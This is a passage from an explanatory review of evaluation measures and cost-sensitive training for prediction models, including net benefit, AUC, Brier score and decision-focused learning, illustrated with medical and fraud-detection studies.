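Something similar happened with ADNEX. In the test on 894 women, it underestimated the risk, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it by fitting a simple regression that adjusted the probabilities without changing their order. They then compared the two versions at a threshold of 10%. (The numbers of flagged tumours after recalibration follow from the percentages they report.)

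| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours flagged, of 434 | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours flagged, of 460 | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration raised most of the probabilities, so more women had a probability above the 10% threshold. The model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, or about eight extra false positives for each extra true positive. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false positives per true positive, so recalibration was only just worthwhile. Anyone judging by accuracy, F1 or the Youden index would have concluded that it had made the model much worse. The gain in net benefit is tiny, though, so the table is better evidence against those three measures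 than for recalibrating ADNEX.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It is 0.53 for Model A and 0.51 for Model B, although B is a much better choice at a threshold of 10%. The formula leaves out true negatives, and its value changes if the analyst swaps the labels "event" and "no event". F1 has still become popular in medicine. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) found fewer than 100 articles mentioning the score in a medical database for 2013 and nearly 3,000 for 2023.

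They tried F1 on four hypothetical tests for a cancer that is dangerous to miss. In their example, 20% of patients have the disease, and doctors would do a biopsy at a risk of 5–10%. The most sensitive test finds 99% of the cancers and correctly clears 47% of the healthy patients, while the least sensitive finds 60% and clears 90%. Per 10,000 patients, the most sensitive test finds 780 more cancers than the least sensitive but leads to 3,440 more unnecessary biopsies. That is 4.4 for each extra cancer found, well within what the doctors would accept. Net benefit is highest for the most sensitive test, but F1 ranks the four tests in the opposite order, with the least sensitive first.

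Analysts can give recall more weight in the F score by raising a parameter, β, but Assel and Vickers show that the value of β needed to rank tests correctly changes with the base rate. In their example, setting β to 3 works when 20% of patients have the cancer. When 12.5% have it and the threshold is 10%, the wrong test scores best.

The Youden index is higher for Model B (0.72) than for Model A (0.39). Model B is the right choice at a threshold of 10%, which is the threshold the index implies here because the base rate is also 10%. If a false negative were only twice as bad as a false positive, Model A would have a lower weighted error total (130 compared with 180), but Model B would still have the higher Youden index.

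Van Calster and colleagues advise against using any of these summary measures for models that support medical decisions, but they don't extend this advice to tasks where true negatives aren't well defined, such as finding lesions in a scan.

### The AUC on trial

The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of events a model flags against the share of non-events it flags as the threshold changes. Calculating it requires no choice of threshold or costs, so different researchers get the same value from the same data. However, the curves of two models often cross, and the model with the larger area may then be worse at every threshold an organisation would consider. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was at least as good as the others across the whole curve.

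Hand's main objection goes deeper. Someone who doesn't know the costs can average the regret over many cost ratios, giving more weight to those that seem more likely. For a calibrated model with base rate π, the AUC turns out to be such an average in disguise:

AUC = 1 − (average regret) / [2π(1 − π)]

The problem with this average is that the model's own predictions determine how much weight each cost ratio gets. To calculate it, you use each case's predicted probability as the value of *c*, find the regret at that value, and average the results over all cases.

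Two calibrated models might predict an event with a base rate of 10%. One gives every case a probability between 8% and 12%. The other gives 90% of cases a probability of 2% and the rest 82%. The AUC weighs the first model's errors as if a false negative were 7 to 12 times as bad as a false positive. It mostly weighs the second model's errors as if a false negative were 49 times as bad, but for a tenth of the weight, it treats a false positive as more than four times as bad as a false negative. But how bad it is to miss a disease doesn't depend on which model a hospital uses. Hand compares using the AUC this way to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

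His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. Researchers can supply their own, and the default is a symmetrical curve that gives most weight to roughly equal costs. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced that default for problems where one outcome is much more common than the other. The new curve peaks at the cost ratio for which the best threshold equals the base rate. The Youden index is questionable because it assumes this same ratio, whereas the new curve only gives it the most weight.

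Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result depends on assuming that people always choose the best threshold for their costs, which they consider too optimistic. Suppose instead that someone uses the predicted probability of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and that the costs vary independently, with every value of *c* equally likely. The expected loss then falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the weights on the costs are the same for every model.

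This interpretation makes the AUC coherent, but it assumes that the decision-maker sets the threshold without looking at the costs. Even a perfect ranking then leads to many errors. On a scale adjusted for the base rate, the expected loss is 1/4 for a perfect ranking and 1/2 for a random one. An organisation that knows roughly what its errors cost has no reason to evaluate models this way.

The interpretation makes more sense for a quota of unknown size, since using a random case's probability as the threshold flags a random share of the cases. Hand notes that if every share is equally likely, the average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC, where π is the base rate. With a base rate of 10% and an AUC of 0.9, a model would find 86% of the events on average, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for this situation.

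Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC only as a measure of discrimination, for which costs are irrelevant. Developers can tell from a low AUC that they need better predictors, but no AUC, however high, shows that a model is useful.

They also reject the common advice to replace the AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve when the event is rare. This area measures something different, because it depends on the base rate and ignores true negatives. It is usually smaller than the AUC, which can make it seem more realistic. People who give this advice also confuse how rare an event is with how bad it is to miss.

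The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hand objects to choosing models for a decision by their AUC, which Van Calster and colleagues don't recommend either. They recommend reporting the AUC with a calibration plot, a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event. The dispute matters most for papers that recommend a model for use but report only its AUC.

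### When the probabilities are off

The AUC doesn't measure calibration. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, as in the earlier example, would leave the AUC unchanged, but the net benefit at a threshold of 10% would fall from 0.443 to 0. The hospital would do much better to give every woman advanced surgery, which would have a net benefit of 0.428, than to use the altered model.

Smaller errors can also make a model useless. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared four versions of a model for a disease with a base rate of 20%. All four had an AUC of 0.75 and differed only in how far their predictions were shifted up or down.

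| | Net benefit at a threshold of 10% |
|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.124 |
| Overestimates risk | 0.116 |
| Treat everybody, without a model | 0.111 |
| Underestimates risk | 0.099 |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.037 |

Underestimating the risk did more harm here because the threshold was below the base rate. When most patients should be treated, the danger is that the model misses people who need treatment. Hoessly explains that overestimating the risk does more harm at thresholds above the base rate, because the model then selects too many healthy people for treatment and can become worse than treating nobody.

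The simplest check of calibration compares how many events occurred with how many the model predicted, but a model can pass it while predicting too high a risk for some patients and too low a risk for others. A calibration plot can reveal these errors by showing the observed event rate at each level of predicted risk. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a second line to the decision curve to show the highest net benefit the model could reach through recalibration alone. If the gap between the lines is large at the relevant thresholds, recalibration is worth the effort. If the gap is small and the net benefit is still poor, the model needs better predictors. Acting on well-calibrated predictions may still not help, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones who benefit most.

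A model can lose its calibration when it moves to a place with a different base rate, as the Public Safety Assessment did. Sometimes a short calculation can fix this. It uses odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case has the event are the odds of the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the case's features are among cases with the event than among cases without it. If the base rate changes from π to π′ and these likelihood ratios stay the same, then

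new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Suppose a developer builds a model where the base rate is 10% and a hospital uses it where the base rate is 2%. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/49, so the hospital should multiply the model's predicted odds by 9/49, or about 0.18.

| Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 62% |

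Dividing the probabilities by five, because the event is five times rarer, would give nearly the right answer for the first two rows but only 18% for the last. The hospital could also leave the predictions unchanged and raise the threshold, since a corrected probability of 10% corresponds to an original one of 38%.

Skipping the correction can lead to worse decisions. If Model B flagged the same shares of events and non-events as before, it would now find 18 of the 20 events in 1,000 cases (still 90% recall) but raise 174 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit would be 0.018 − 0.174/9 = −0.001, slightly worse than flagging nobody.

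The correction works only if nothing but the base rate has changed. A general practice sees fewer cancers than a specialist hospital, and it tends to see them at an earlier stage, when the symptoms are milder. The likelihood ratios are then different too, and the practice would have to recalibrate the model using its own patients' outcomes.

### Averaging over thresholds

If the decision curves of two models cross within the plausible range of thresholds, the better model depends on which thresholds matter most. Two of the oldest measures address this by averaging the regret over many thresholds.

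The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the case contributes (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If it doesn't happen, the case contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The score is strictly proper, which according to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* means that only the true probabilities give the lowest expected score. Whether a score is good depends on the base rate, because predicting the base rate for everyone scores 0.25 when the base rate is 50% and 0.09 when it is 10%.

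The link to regret takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Take a case in which the event occurs and the model gives it a probability of *p*. The organisation fails to act whenever its threshold *c* is above *p*, and each such failure costs 1 − *c*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the regret is (1 − *p*)²/2.
2. In a case without the event, the organisation acts needlessly whenever *c* is at or below *p*, which costs *c*. The average regret is *p*²/2.
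3. Both results are half of the squared difference, so the Brier score is twice the average regret when every threshold is equally likely.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. It is also an average of regret over thresholds, but each threshold *c* has a weight of 1/[*c*(1 − *c*)]. A threshold of 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. This makes log loss more sensitive to errors in decisions where one mistake is far worse than the other.

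Assel and colleagues object that the Brier score can favour the wrong test. Their example is a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Missing the spread leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is fairly harmless, so the threshold for removing them should be low. They compare a specific test, which finds 50% of the affected patients and clears 95% of the others, with a sensitive test, which finds 95% and clears 50%. The specific test has the better Brier score, 0.14 compared with 0.41, but the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%, 0.169 compared with 0.098. Treating nobody also has a much better Brier score (0.20) than treating everybody (0.80).

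Part of the gap comes from treating a positive result as a probability of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which turns the Brier score into the error rate. Assel and colleagues repeated the calculation with the actual risk after each result. The scores were then much closer, at 0.117 and 0.139, but the specific test still had the better score.

Hoessly's checks help to explain why. After a negative result on the specific test, a patient still has a risk of nearly 12%. At a threshold of 5%, the test is useless because everyone should be treated whatever it shows. But it is useful at all thresholds from 12% to 71%, while the sensitive test is useful only from 2% to 32%. The Brier score covers all thresholds from 0% to 100%, so the specific test gains from its performance at thresholds that no doctor would use for this decision.

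Flores and colleagues accept this criticism of the ordinary Brier score and propose a bounded version, which averages regret only over a plausible range of thresholds, say 5% to 20%. To calculate it, the analyst raises every prediction below 5% to 5%, lowers every prediction above 20% to 20%, computes the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment. A prediction of 60% counts the same as one of 20%, since both lead to action at every threshold in the range. Log loss also has a bounded version. When Flores and colleagues repeated the comparisons by Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score ranked the tests in much the same order as net benefit did at a 5% threshold.

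Flores and colleagues use the example of tamoxifen, a drug that some women take to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on whether to recommend it when a woman's risk of the disease is 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared two regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They trained one of the XGBoost versions with a focus on the 2% threshold.

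| | Best of the other three models | XGBoost focused on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66–3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66–3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The focused model has the worst overall Brier score and log loss of the four, but its regret within the relevant range is about a fifth lower. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a ranking of models. The example is weaker evidence for the focused model itself, because all four models rank women only a little better than chance.

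Someone must still choose the range for a bounded score, which takes the same clinical judgement as reading a decision curve, but Flores and colleagues argue that a range is easier to choose than a full set of weights. The H measure and the *Weighted Brier Score* (2024), another attempt to build clinical usefulness into the Brier score, both need such weights. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout the plausible range, averaging is unnecessary.

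### Comparing decision curves with cost curves

Computer scientists use a similar plot to the decision curve, called a cost curve, which shows the average cost of errors, so lower is better. Its horizontal axis can show *c*, the false positive's share of the two error costs. The original version assumes that the organisation finds the best threshold for every *c*. In a variant called the Brier curve, the organisation trusts the model's probabilities and uses *c* as the threshold. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, and the area between the two curves is the part of the score due to poor calibration.

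Millard and colleagues prove that the Brier curve and the decision curve always rank models the same way at any one threshold. The rankings can differ when someone combines results from several thresholds, because the two curves weight errors differently as the threshold rises. In a decision curve, a false negative always has a weight of 1, and a higher threshold only increases the weight of a false positive. In a Brier curve, the two weights always add up to 2, so a higher threshold also reduces the weight of a false negative.

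| Threshold | Decision curve: false negative, false positive | Brier curve: false negative, false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1, 0.05 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| 40% | 1, 0.67 | 1.2, 0.8 |

This can change which model scores better. Suppose a hospital must choose either Model A or Model B for two equally large groups of patients, one with a threshold of 5% and the other with a threshold of 40%. Model B is better for the first group and Model A for the second. Using the decision curve's costs, Model A has the higher average net benefit (0.036 compared with 0.032). Using the Brier curve's costs, Model B has the lower average cost (0.088 compared with 0.098).

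The right costs depend on why the thresholds differ. In the earlier prostate biopsy example, the threshold rises with age while the cost of a false negative falls. This is closer to the Brier curve's assumption, though the two costs need not change at the same rate. With two osteoporosis drugs, the threshold is higher for the more effective but more expensive one, and the decision curve's assumption holds only if the extra benefit and extra expense cancel out exactly. Millard and colleagues find that neither set of costs is right in general. They recommend working out the costs for each patient group or treatment before averaging, then using them in whichever curve people prefer to read.

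## Should costs shape the model itself or only the use of its output?

The measures in the previous section are for comparing finished models, but a developer can also use the costs earlier, during training. In training, the developer chooses the model's numbers, such as the coefficients of a regression, to minimise a measure of error on past cases, called the loss. In a two-stage approach, the developer trains with an ordinary loss, such as log loss, to get accurate probabilities, and the organisation then uses its costs to choose a threshold. In cost-sensitive training, the developer includes the costs in the loss.

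If the predicted probabilities are correct, the two-stage approach already gives the lowest expected cost, so cost-sensitive training cannot improve on it. Such training can help only when the probabilities are wrong, by making them more accurate where an error would change an expensive decision.

### Rebalancing the training data

The most common way to make training cost-sensitive, according to Elkan, is to change the proportions of events and non-events in the training data. Standard software classifies cases at a threshold of 0.5. To make the software's threshold *t*₀ work like the right threshold *t*, he proves that the developer should multiply the number of non-events by

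[*t*/(1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *t*₀)/*t*₀]

Suppose the training data contain 100 events and 900 non-events, and a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive. The right threshold is 0.1, so the multiplier is 1/9 and the developer keeps only 100 of the non-events. This multiplies the odds of the event by nine, so a case with a true risk of 10% now gets a probability of 50%, which is the software's threshold.

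Elkan proves the formula but advises against using it for the two kinds of model he examines. Bayesian classifiers, such as naive Bayes, build one description of cases with the event and another of cases without it. Removing non-events at random changes only the base rate, apart from chance variation in the descriptions. Moving the threshold has the same effect without discarding any data.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups by applying one test at a time, such as whether a payment exceeds €500. At each step, the algorithm picks the test that best separates events from non-events. Elkan proves that under one measure of separation this choice doesn't depend on the base rate, and he argues that under other measures the base rate usually has little effect. The base rate matters much more for pruning, which removes branches that don't improve accuracy. When events are rare, a popular tree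 algorithm often prunes the tree to a single group and never predicts the event. This may be one reason rebalancing has seemed to help.

Elkan's solution is to leave the tree unpruned and smooth its probabilities. If a group contains only three past cases and all of them had the event, an estimate of 100% is too high. Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each group, which lowers the estimate in this example to 4/5, or 80%.

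Rebalancing also has practical drawbacks, which Petrides and Verbeke (2020) list in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning*. Discarding non-events loses information, since it removes 800 of the 1,000 cases in the example above. Duplicating events keeps all the data but slows training, and the model may overfit the repeated cases.

Elkan's argument extends to logistic regression if the model has the right form. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the case's features. Multiplying all the odds by nine adds the same constant to every logarithm, so only the constant term of the regression changes. Costs can make a real difference to training when the form is wrong, for example because the real risk rises with age and then falls. No coefficients can then fit all the cases, and rebalancing changes which cases the model fits best.

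### Putting costs into the loss

A developer can multiply each case's contribution to the loss by the cost of getting it wrong, instead of discarding or duplicating cases. This also works when costs vary from case to case. Suppose blocking a payment costs a bank €10 in staff time, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. A €1,000 fraud then gets a weight of 990, which is what the bank saves by catching it, and each legitimate payment gets a weight of 10. Methods that ignore the cost of correct decisions would give the fraud a weight of 1,000. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten (2015) point out this flaw in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees*.

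Correa Bahnsen and colleagues use costs to grow the tree, which Elkan thought unnecessary. At each step, their algorithm picks the question that most reduces the total cost, assuming each resulting group gets the cheaper decision. They then combined many such trees and tested them on five datasets from fraud detection, credit scoring, marketing and customer retention. The combination saved more money than the earlier methods on three datasets and about the same on the other two.

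Growing a tree this way can miss useful splits. If the threshold is 10%, splitting a group with a 5% risk into halves with risks of 1% and 9% saves nothing, because the bank would approve all the payments anyway. The algorithm therefore assigns the split no value, even if one more split would have isolated some payments with a 30% risk.

In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020), Höppner, Baesens and colleagues train directly on the bank's expected losses. They built two models. One, cslogit, is a form of logistic regression. The other, csboost, adapts XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting in which each new decision tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, *A*, and blocking any payment has a fixed cost, *c*, for investigating it and contacting the card holder. The right threshold for a payment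 is therefore *c*/*A*. Both models minimise the average expected cost over *N* payments:

average expected cost = (1/*N*) × Σ [*y* × (1 − *s*) × *A* + *s* × *c*]

Here *y* is 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a legitimate one, and *s* is the model's score, between 0 and 1. The formula treats the score as the chance that the bank blocks the payment.

Training on expected cost changes what the score means. Suppose a €1,000 payment has a 10% probability of fraud and blocking it costs *c* = €10. Approving it loses €100 on average, so the expected cost is 100 × (1 − *s*) + 10*s* = 100 − 90*s*. This is lowest when the score *s* is 1, whereas log loss would be lowest at 0.1. Training therefore pushes the score towards 0 or 1, depending on which decision is cheaper, rather than towards the probability of fraud. Höppner and colleagues still compare the score with *c*/*A*, a threshold meant for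 calibrated probabilities, which may not be the best one for these scores.

They also found that very different coefficients could have almost the same expected cost, which made the minimum hard to find. To stabilise the search, they started from the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression and added a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero.

They tested the models on a public dataset of European card payments and on data from a large bank. In each of five rounds, they trained on half of the payments, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The ordinary models used the same payment-specific thresholds as the cost-sensitive ones, so the two kinds of model differed only in how they were trained.

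| | Public data | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 284,807 | 31,763 |
| Frauds | 492 (0.17%) | 506 (1.6%) |
| Middle third of frauds, by amount | €1.10 to €99.99 | €1,999 to €5,000 |
| Saving per payment, cslogit over logistic regression | about €0.014 | €0.62 |
| Saving per payment, csboost over ordinary boosting | about €0.001 | €3.25 |

(The savings in the public data follow from reported totals of €2,006 and €169 on test sets of about 142,000 payments.)

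Höppner and colleagues note that saving €0.62 per payment matters when a bank processes over 100,000 payments a day. The bank would save €62,000 a day on 100,000 payments, but only if they resembled the test data. Frauds made up 1.6% of the payments in that data, and most were for thousands of euros. A bank with rarer and smaller frauds would save much less, judging by the public data. Höppner and colleagues also assume that the models' scores are calibrated. Some of the gain may come from poor calibration in the ordinary models, in which case recalibrating them might close part of the gap without cost-sensitive training.

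In the bank data, cslogit saved the most money but had the worst F1 score. F1 counts every fraud equally, however small. In the public data, a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10, and a bank that spends €10 to stop one of these loses money.

### When an optimiser makes the decision

A threshold works when the bank can decide on each payment separately. But a delivery company has to choose a whole route at once, and a shop has to divide its budget between products. Organisations often make such decisions in two stages, known as predict-then-optimise. A model predicts the unknown quantities, such as travel times, and software called an optimiser then searches for the best allowed plan as if the predictions were true.

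Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, argue that developers should judge the predictions by the plan they lead to. Let **c** be the list of true costs, **ĉ** the predicted costs, and *w*(**ĉ**) the plan that the optimiser chooses when given the predictions. The decision regret is

regret = **c** · *w*(**ĉ**) − **c** · *w*(**c**)

which is the true cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best plan. Ordinary yes-or-no classification turns out to be a special case, so fraud detection and routing raise the same question about training.

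Suppose a driver chooses between two routes whose true costs are 10 and 11. The last column of this table shows the SPO+ loss, explained below.

| Predicted costs | Total squared error | Route chosen | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 16 | 50 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 0.72 | Second | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10.5 and 10.4 | 0.61 | Second | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 | 0.32 | First | 0 | 0.6 |

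Suppose the two routes actually cost 10 and 11. Predictions of 15 and 16 are far too high, but the driver still takes the cheaper route because the predictions are in the right order. If the model instead predicts 10.6 and 10.4, each prediction is off by only 0.6, but the driver takes the more expensive route. Someone training the model to reduce squared error would greatly prefer the second pair.

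Decision-focused learning trains a model to reduce the cost of the decisions made from its predictions. Using regret directly as the loss rarely works, because most training algorithms test small changes to the model and move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Changing the first prediction from 10.6 to 10.5 is an improvement, but the regret stays at 1 until the prediction falls below 10.4, when it drops to 0. Liu's (2026) tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* describes this as a general property of problems with linear costs. Regret is flat wherever small changes in the predictions leave the plan the same, and it jumps where the plan changes, so the algorithm has no direction to follow.

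Researchers get round this with a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise and has low values when regret is low. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed SPO+, one of the first and most popular:

SPO+ = max over all plans *w* of [(**c** − 2**ĉ**) · *w*] + 2**ĉ** · *w*(**c**) − **c** · *w*(**c**)

For predictions of 10.6 and 10.4, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract twice each prediction from the true cost. This gives 10 − 21.2 = −11.2 for the first route and 11 − 20.8 = −9.8 for the second. The maximum is −9.8.
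2. Add twice the predicted cost of the route that is truly best, 2 × 10.6 = 21.2.
3. Subtract the true cost of that route, 10. The result is 1.4.

In this example, SPO+ simplifies to 1 − 2*g*, or 0 if that is negative, where *g* is the predicted cost of the second route minus that of the first. It falls steadily as the predictions move towards the right order, so 10.5 gets a lower loss than 10.6. SPO+ builds in a margin of safety by not reaching 0 until *g* is 0.5, half the true difference. Predictions of 10.4 and 10.6 therefore still have a loss of 0.6, even though the driver takes the right route. SPO+ is also never lower than the regret, so a model with an SPO+ of 0 on the training data has zero regret there.

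Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, minimising SPO+ also minimises regret. The proof requires the distribution of costs to be continuous and symmetric around its average, and they give examples where SPO+ fails without these conditions. Least squares has the same guarantee without needing symmetry, so any advantage of SPO+ has to come from cases where the model can't fit the true relationship.

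They illustrate this with 20 data points for two routes whose costs depend on a single feature in a curved way. The model can only use a straight line for each route. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the driver switches routes at the wrong point. The lines trained on regret fit the data poorly, but they cross where the true costs do and lead to no mistakes on the 20 points. In larger simulations of routing problems, the benefit of SPO+ grew as the true relationship became less linear. A linear model trained with SPO+ did better than random forests, a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

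Stock levels are different because the best forecast may not be the average. In Liu's example, a shop pays *a* for each item it orders and loses *b* for each sale it misses because it has run out. The shop minimizes its average cost by ordering the quantity that demand stays below with probability (*b* − *a*)/*b*. If an item costs 2 and a missed sale costs 10, this probability is 80%. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, the best order is therefore 130, which costs 280 on average, while ordering the average demand of 100 costs 325. A two-stage approach can still find the best order, but it has to predict the distribution of demand. With several products, there may be no single forecast for each product that leads to the best orders.

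### Which approach makes better decisions?

In theory, the better approach depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches how the data arise. A straight line is misspecified if the true relationship is curved. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compare the approaches in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. When data are plentiful, training on the decisions gives lower regret if the model is misspecified, but the two-stage approach is better if the model is well specified, in that it is no more likely than training on the decisions to exceed any given amount of regret.

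In large samples, regret depends on the squared errors in the model's estimates. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting such models, makes these errors about as small as the data allow. Training on decisions uses less of the information in the data. In the routing example, training on regret can't distinguish predictions of 15 and 16 from perfect predictions, because their regret is the same.

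These results leave open what to do with little data. A small sample makes the lost information matter more, but it also forces developers to use simple models, which are more likely to be misspecified. Cost-sensitive training has a further problem when a few cases carry most of the cost, because chance features of those cases can strongly influence the model. In the public card data, frauds of more than €99.99 dominate the expected cost, but each training half contained only about 82 of them among about 246 frauds.

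Liu suggests collecting data where it affects the decision. In his example, one route always costs 1 and the cost of the other depends on travel conditions. More data from conditions where one route is clearly better would improve the predictions without changing any decision. Data from conditions where the routes cost about the same is more useful.

A recent experiment only partly fits the theory. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, used records of 48,784 patients to simulate dividing a health-care budget. A model predicted how much each patient would benefit, and an optimiser divided the budget to favour patients who would otherwise gain little. Wang and Chen trained a linear model and two neural networks on squared error, on regret, and on a combination of the two. The table shows regret as a fraction of the best possible score,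 averaged over five runs.

| | Two-stage | Regret only | Regret and squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.193 | 0.229 | 0.130 |
| Small network | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Larger network | 0.139 | 0.129 | 0.129 |

The two-stage approach improves as the model becomes more flexible, as the theory predicts. The linear model should have gained the most from training on regret, but it got worse. The last column shows that a linear model can reach a regret of 0.130, so training on regret alone either failed to find a good solution or found one that didn't carry over to new patients. Adding squared error seems to have guided the training.

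The combined loss also gave much better predictions than regret alone. For the larger network, the mean squared error was about 130 with the combined loss, 270 with regret only and 119 with the two-stage approach. This matters if staff read the predictions as well as the final plan.

In a second, artificial problem with three resources, Wang and Chen again found that the advantage of decision-focused training shrank as the model became more flexible, and little of it remained with the larger network. The best decision-focused method then lowered regret by about 3% in one version, while training on regret alone did slightly worse than the two-stage approach in all five versions. These differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In both problems, the larger network's advantage from decision-focused training disappeared when the optimiser gave less weight to the people who gained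 least, because small prediction errors then had less effect on the allocation.

A sensible first step is therefore to train an accurate model in two stages and measure its regret on new cases. If the regret is large and a more flexible model doesn't reduce it, decision-focused training is worth trying, preferably with a combined loss.

### Changing costs and computing time

Costs often change after training. If the cost of blocking a payment rises from €10 to €20, a bank with calibrated probabilities only has to double its thresholds, but a bank that built the old cost into the training data or the loss function has to retrain the model. Calibrated probabilities also let organisations with different costs share a model, such as hospitals that disagree about the threshold for surgery, because each can set its own threshold.

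Changes in the available plans cause similar trouble, because predictions that led to the best choice among the old plans can do worse than other predictions once the plans change. Suppose a third route opens in the routing example, with a known cost of 12. With predictions of 15 and 16 for the original routes, the driver now takes the new one, for a regret of 2. The more accurate predictions of 10.6 and 10.4 still lead to a regret of only 1.

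Decision-focused training also takes longer. The extra time is trivial for a yes-or-no decision. Fitting cslogit to half of the public card data took 4.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 for ordinary logistic regression. But SPO+ solves an optimisation problem for every training example on every pass through the data, so 400 examples and 100 passes mean 40,000 problems. A single large routing or scheduling problem can take a long time to solve.

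Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, reduce this computation by running the optimiser only occasionally. Each run also measures how much one more unit of each scarce resource would improve the plan. Between runs, the algorithm subtracts these amounts from the predicted values and uses a smooth approximation of the optimiser's choice. Running the optimiser every 20 passes would cut the 40,000 problems to 2,000.

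In tests on matching people to locations and choosing items that fit within a limit, the method reached low regret much sooner than SPO+. On the larger problems, another method, which calculates how the optimiser's solution changes with each prediction, eventually had slightly lower regret but took around 100 times as long. The first method's shortcut works only for problems that involve picking one option from each of several groups, though many standard problems have this form.

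### How much could equally good models cost?

Several models can fit the data about equally well and still lead to different plans. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2013), in *Machine Learning with Operational Costs*, ask how much the plan's cost varies among these models. An organisation needs to know this range when it sets a budget, and can't get it from a single best model.

Their method adds a term to the ordinary loss:

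loss = prediction error + *k* × cost of the cheapest plan under the model's predictions

When *k* is 0, this is the two-stage approach. A positive *k* favours models that imply a low cost, and a negative *k* favours models that imply a high one. Tulabandhula and Rudin gradually move *k* away from 0 and stop when the model no longer fits the data reasonably well. The costs found in the process form the range.

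In their first example, a clinic has six stations, such as X-ray and the blood laboratory, and some can't start until others have finished. A regression uses the number of patients at each station to predict how long it will need, and the optimiser schedules the stations to make the working day as short as possible. Optimistic models implied a day up to 16% shorter than the two-stage model did, while the fit (*R*², the share of the variation the model explains) changed by only about 3.5%. The ordinary regression's fit differed almost as much between the training data and new data, so the clinic had no good reason to rule out the optimistic models.

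In a second example, a developer wants to buy the three most valuable of six properties. A pessimistic model lowered their predicted total value by about 6.5%, with a similarly small change in fit, and changed which properties she should buy. In the third, a call centre has to staff three overlapping shifts. Optimistic models lowered the number of staff required by about 9% and changed the fit by less than 4%.

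As Elmachtoub and Grigas point out, these costs come from the models' own predictions, not from actual outcomes. A model that predicts short X-ray times makes the clinic's day look short, however long the X-rays actually take. The method can therefore show how uncertain a budget is, but not which model will lead to the cheapest plan.

Tulabandhula and Rudin suggest that managers who expect to be lucky could budget for the lower end of the range. The clinic results gave some support for this, because the lowest-cost models also fitted the data best. Managers at the call centre have more reason to be careful, since callers would have to wait if the optimistic forecast proved wrong. They could instead budget for the most expensive model that still fits the data, which Tulabandhula and Rudin also propose.

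## What if there are more flagged cases than people to handle them?

An organisation may not have enough staff, beds or money to act on every case at or above the decision threshold. Its capacity is the number of flagged cases it can act on. If a model flags more cases than that, some of the events it finds get no response, and the model with the higher calculated net benefit can be the worse one to use.

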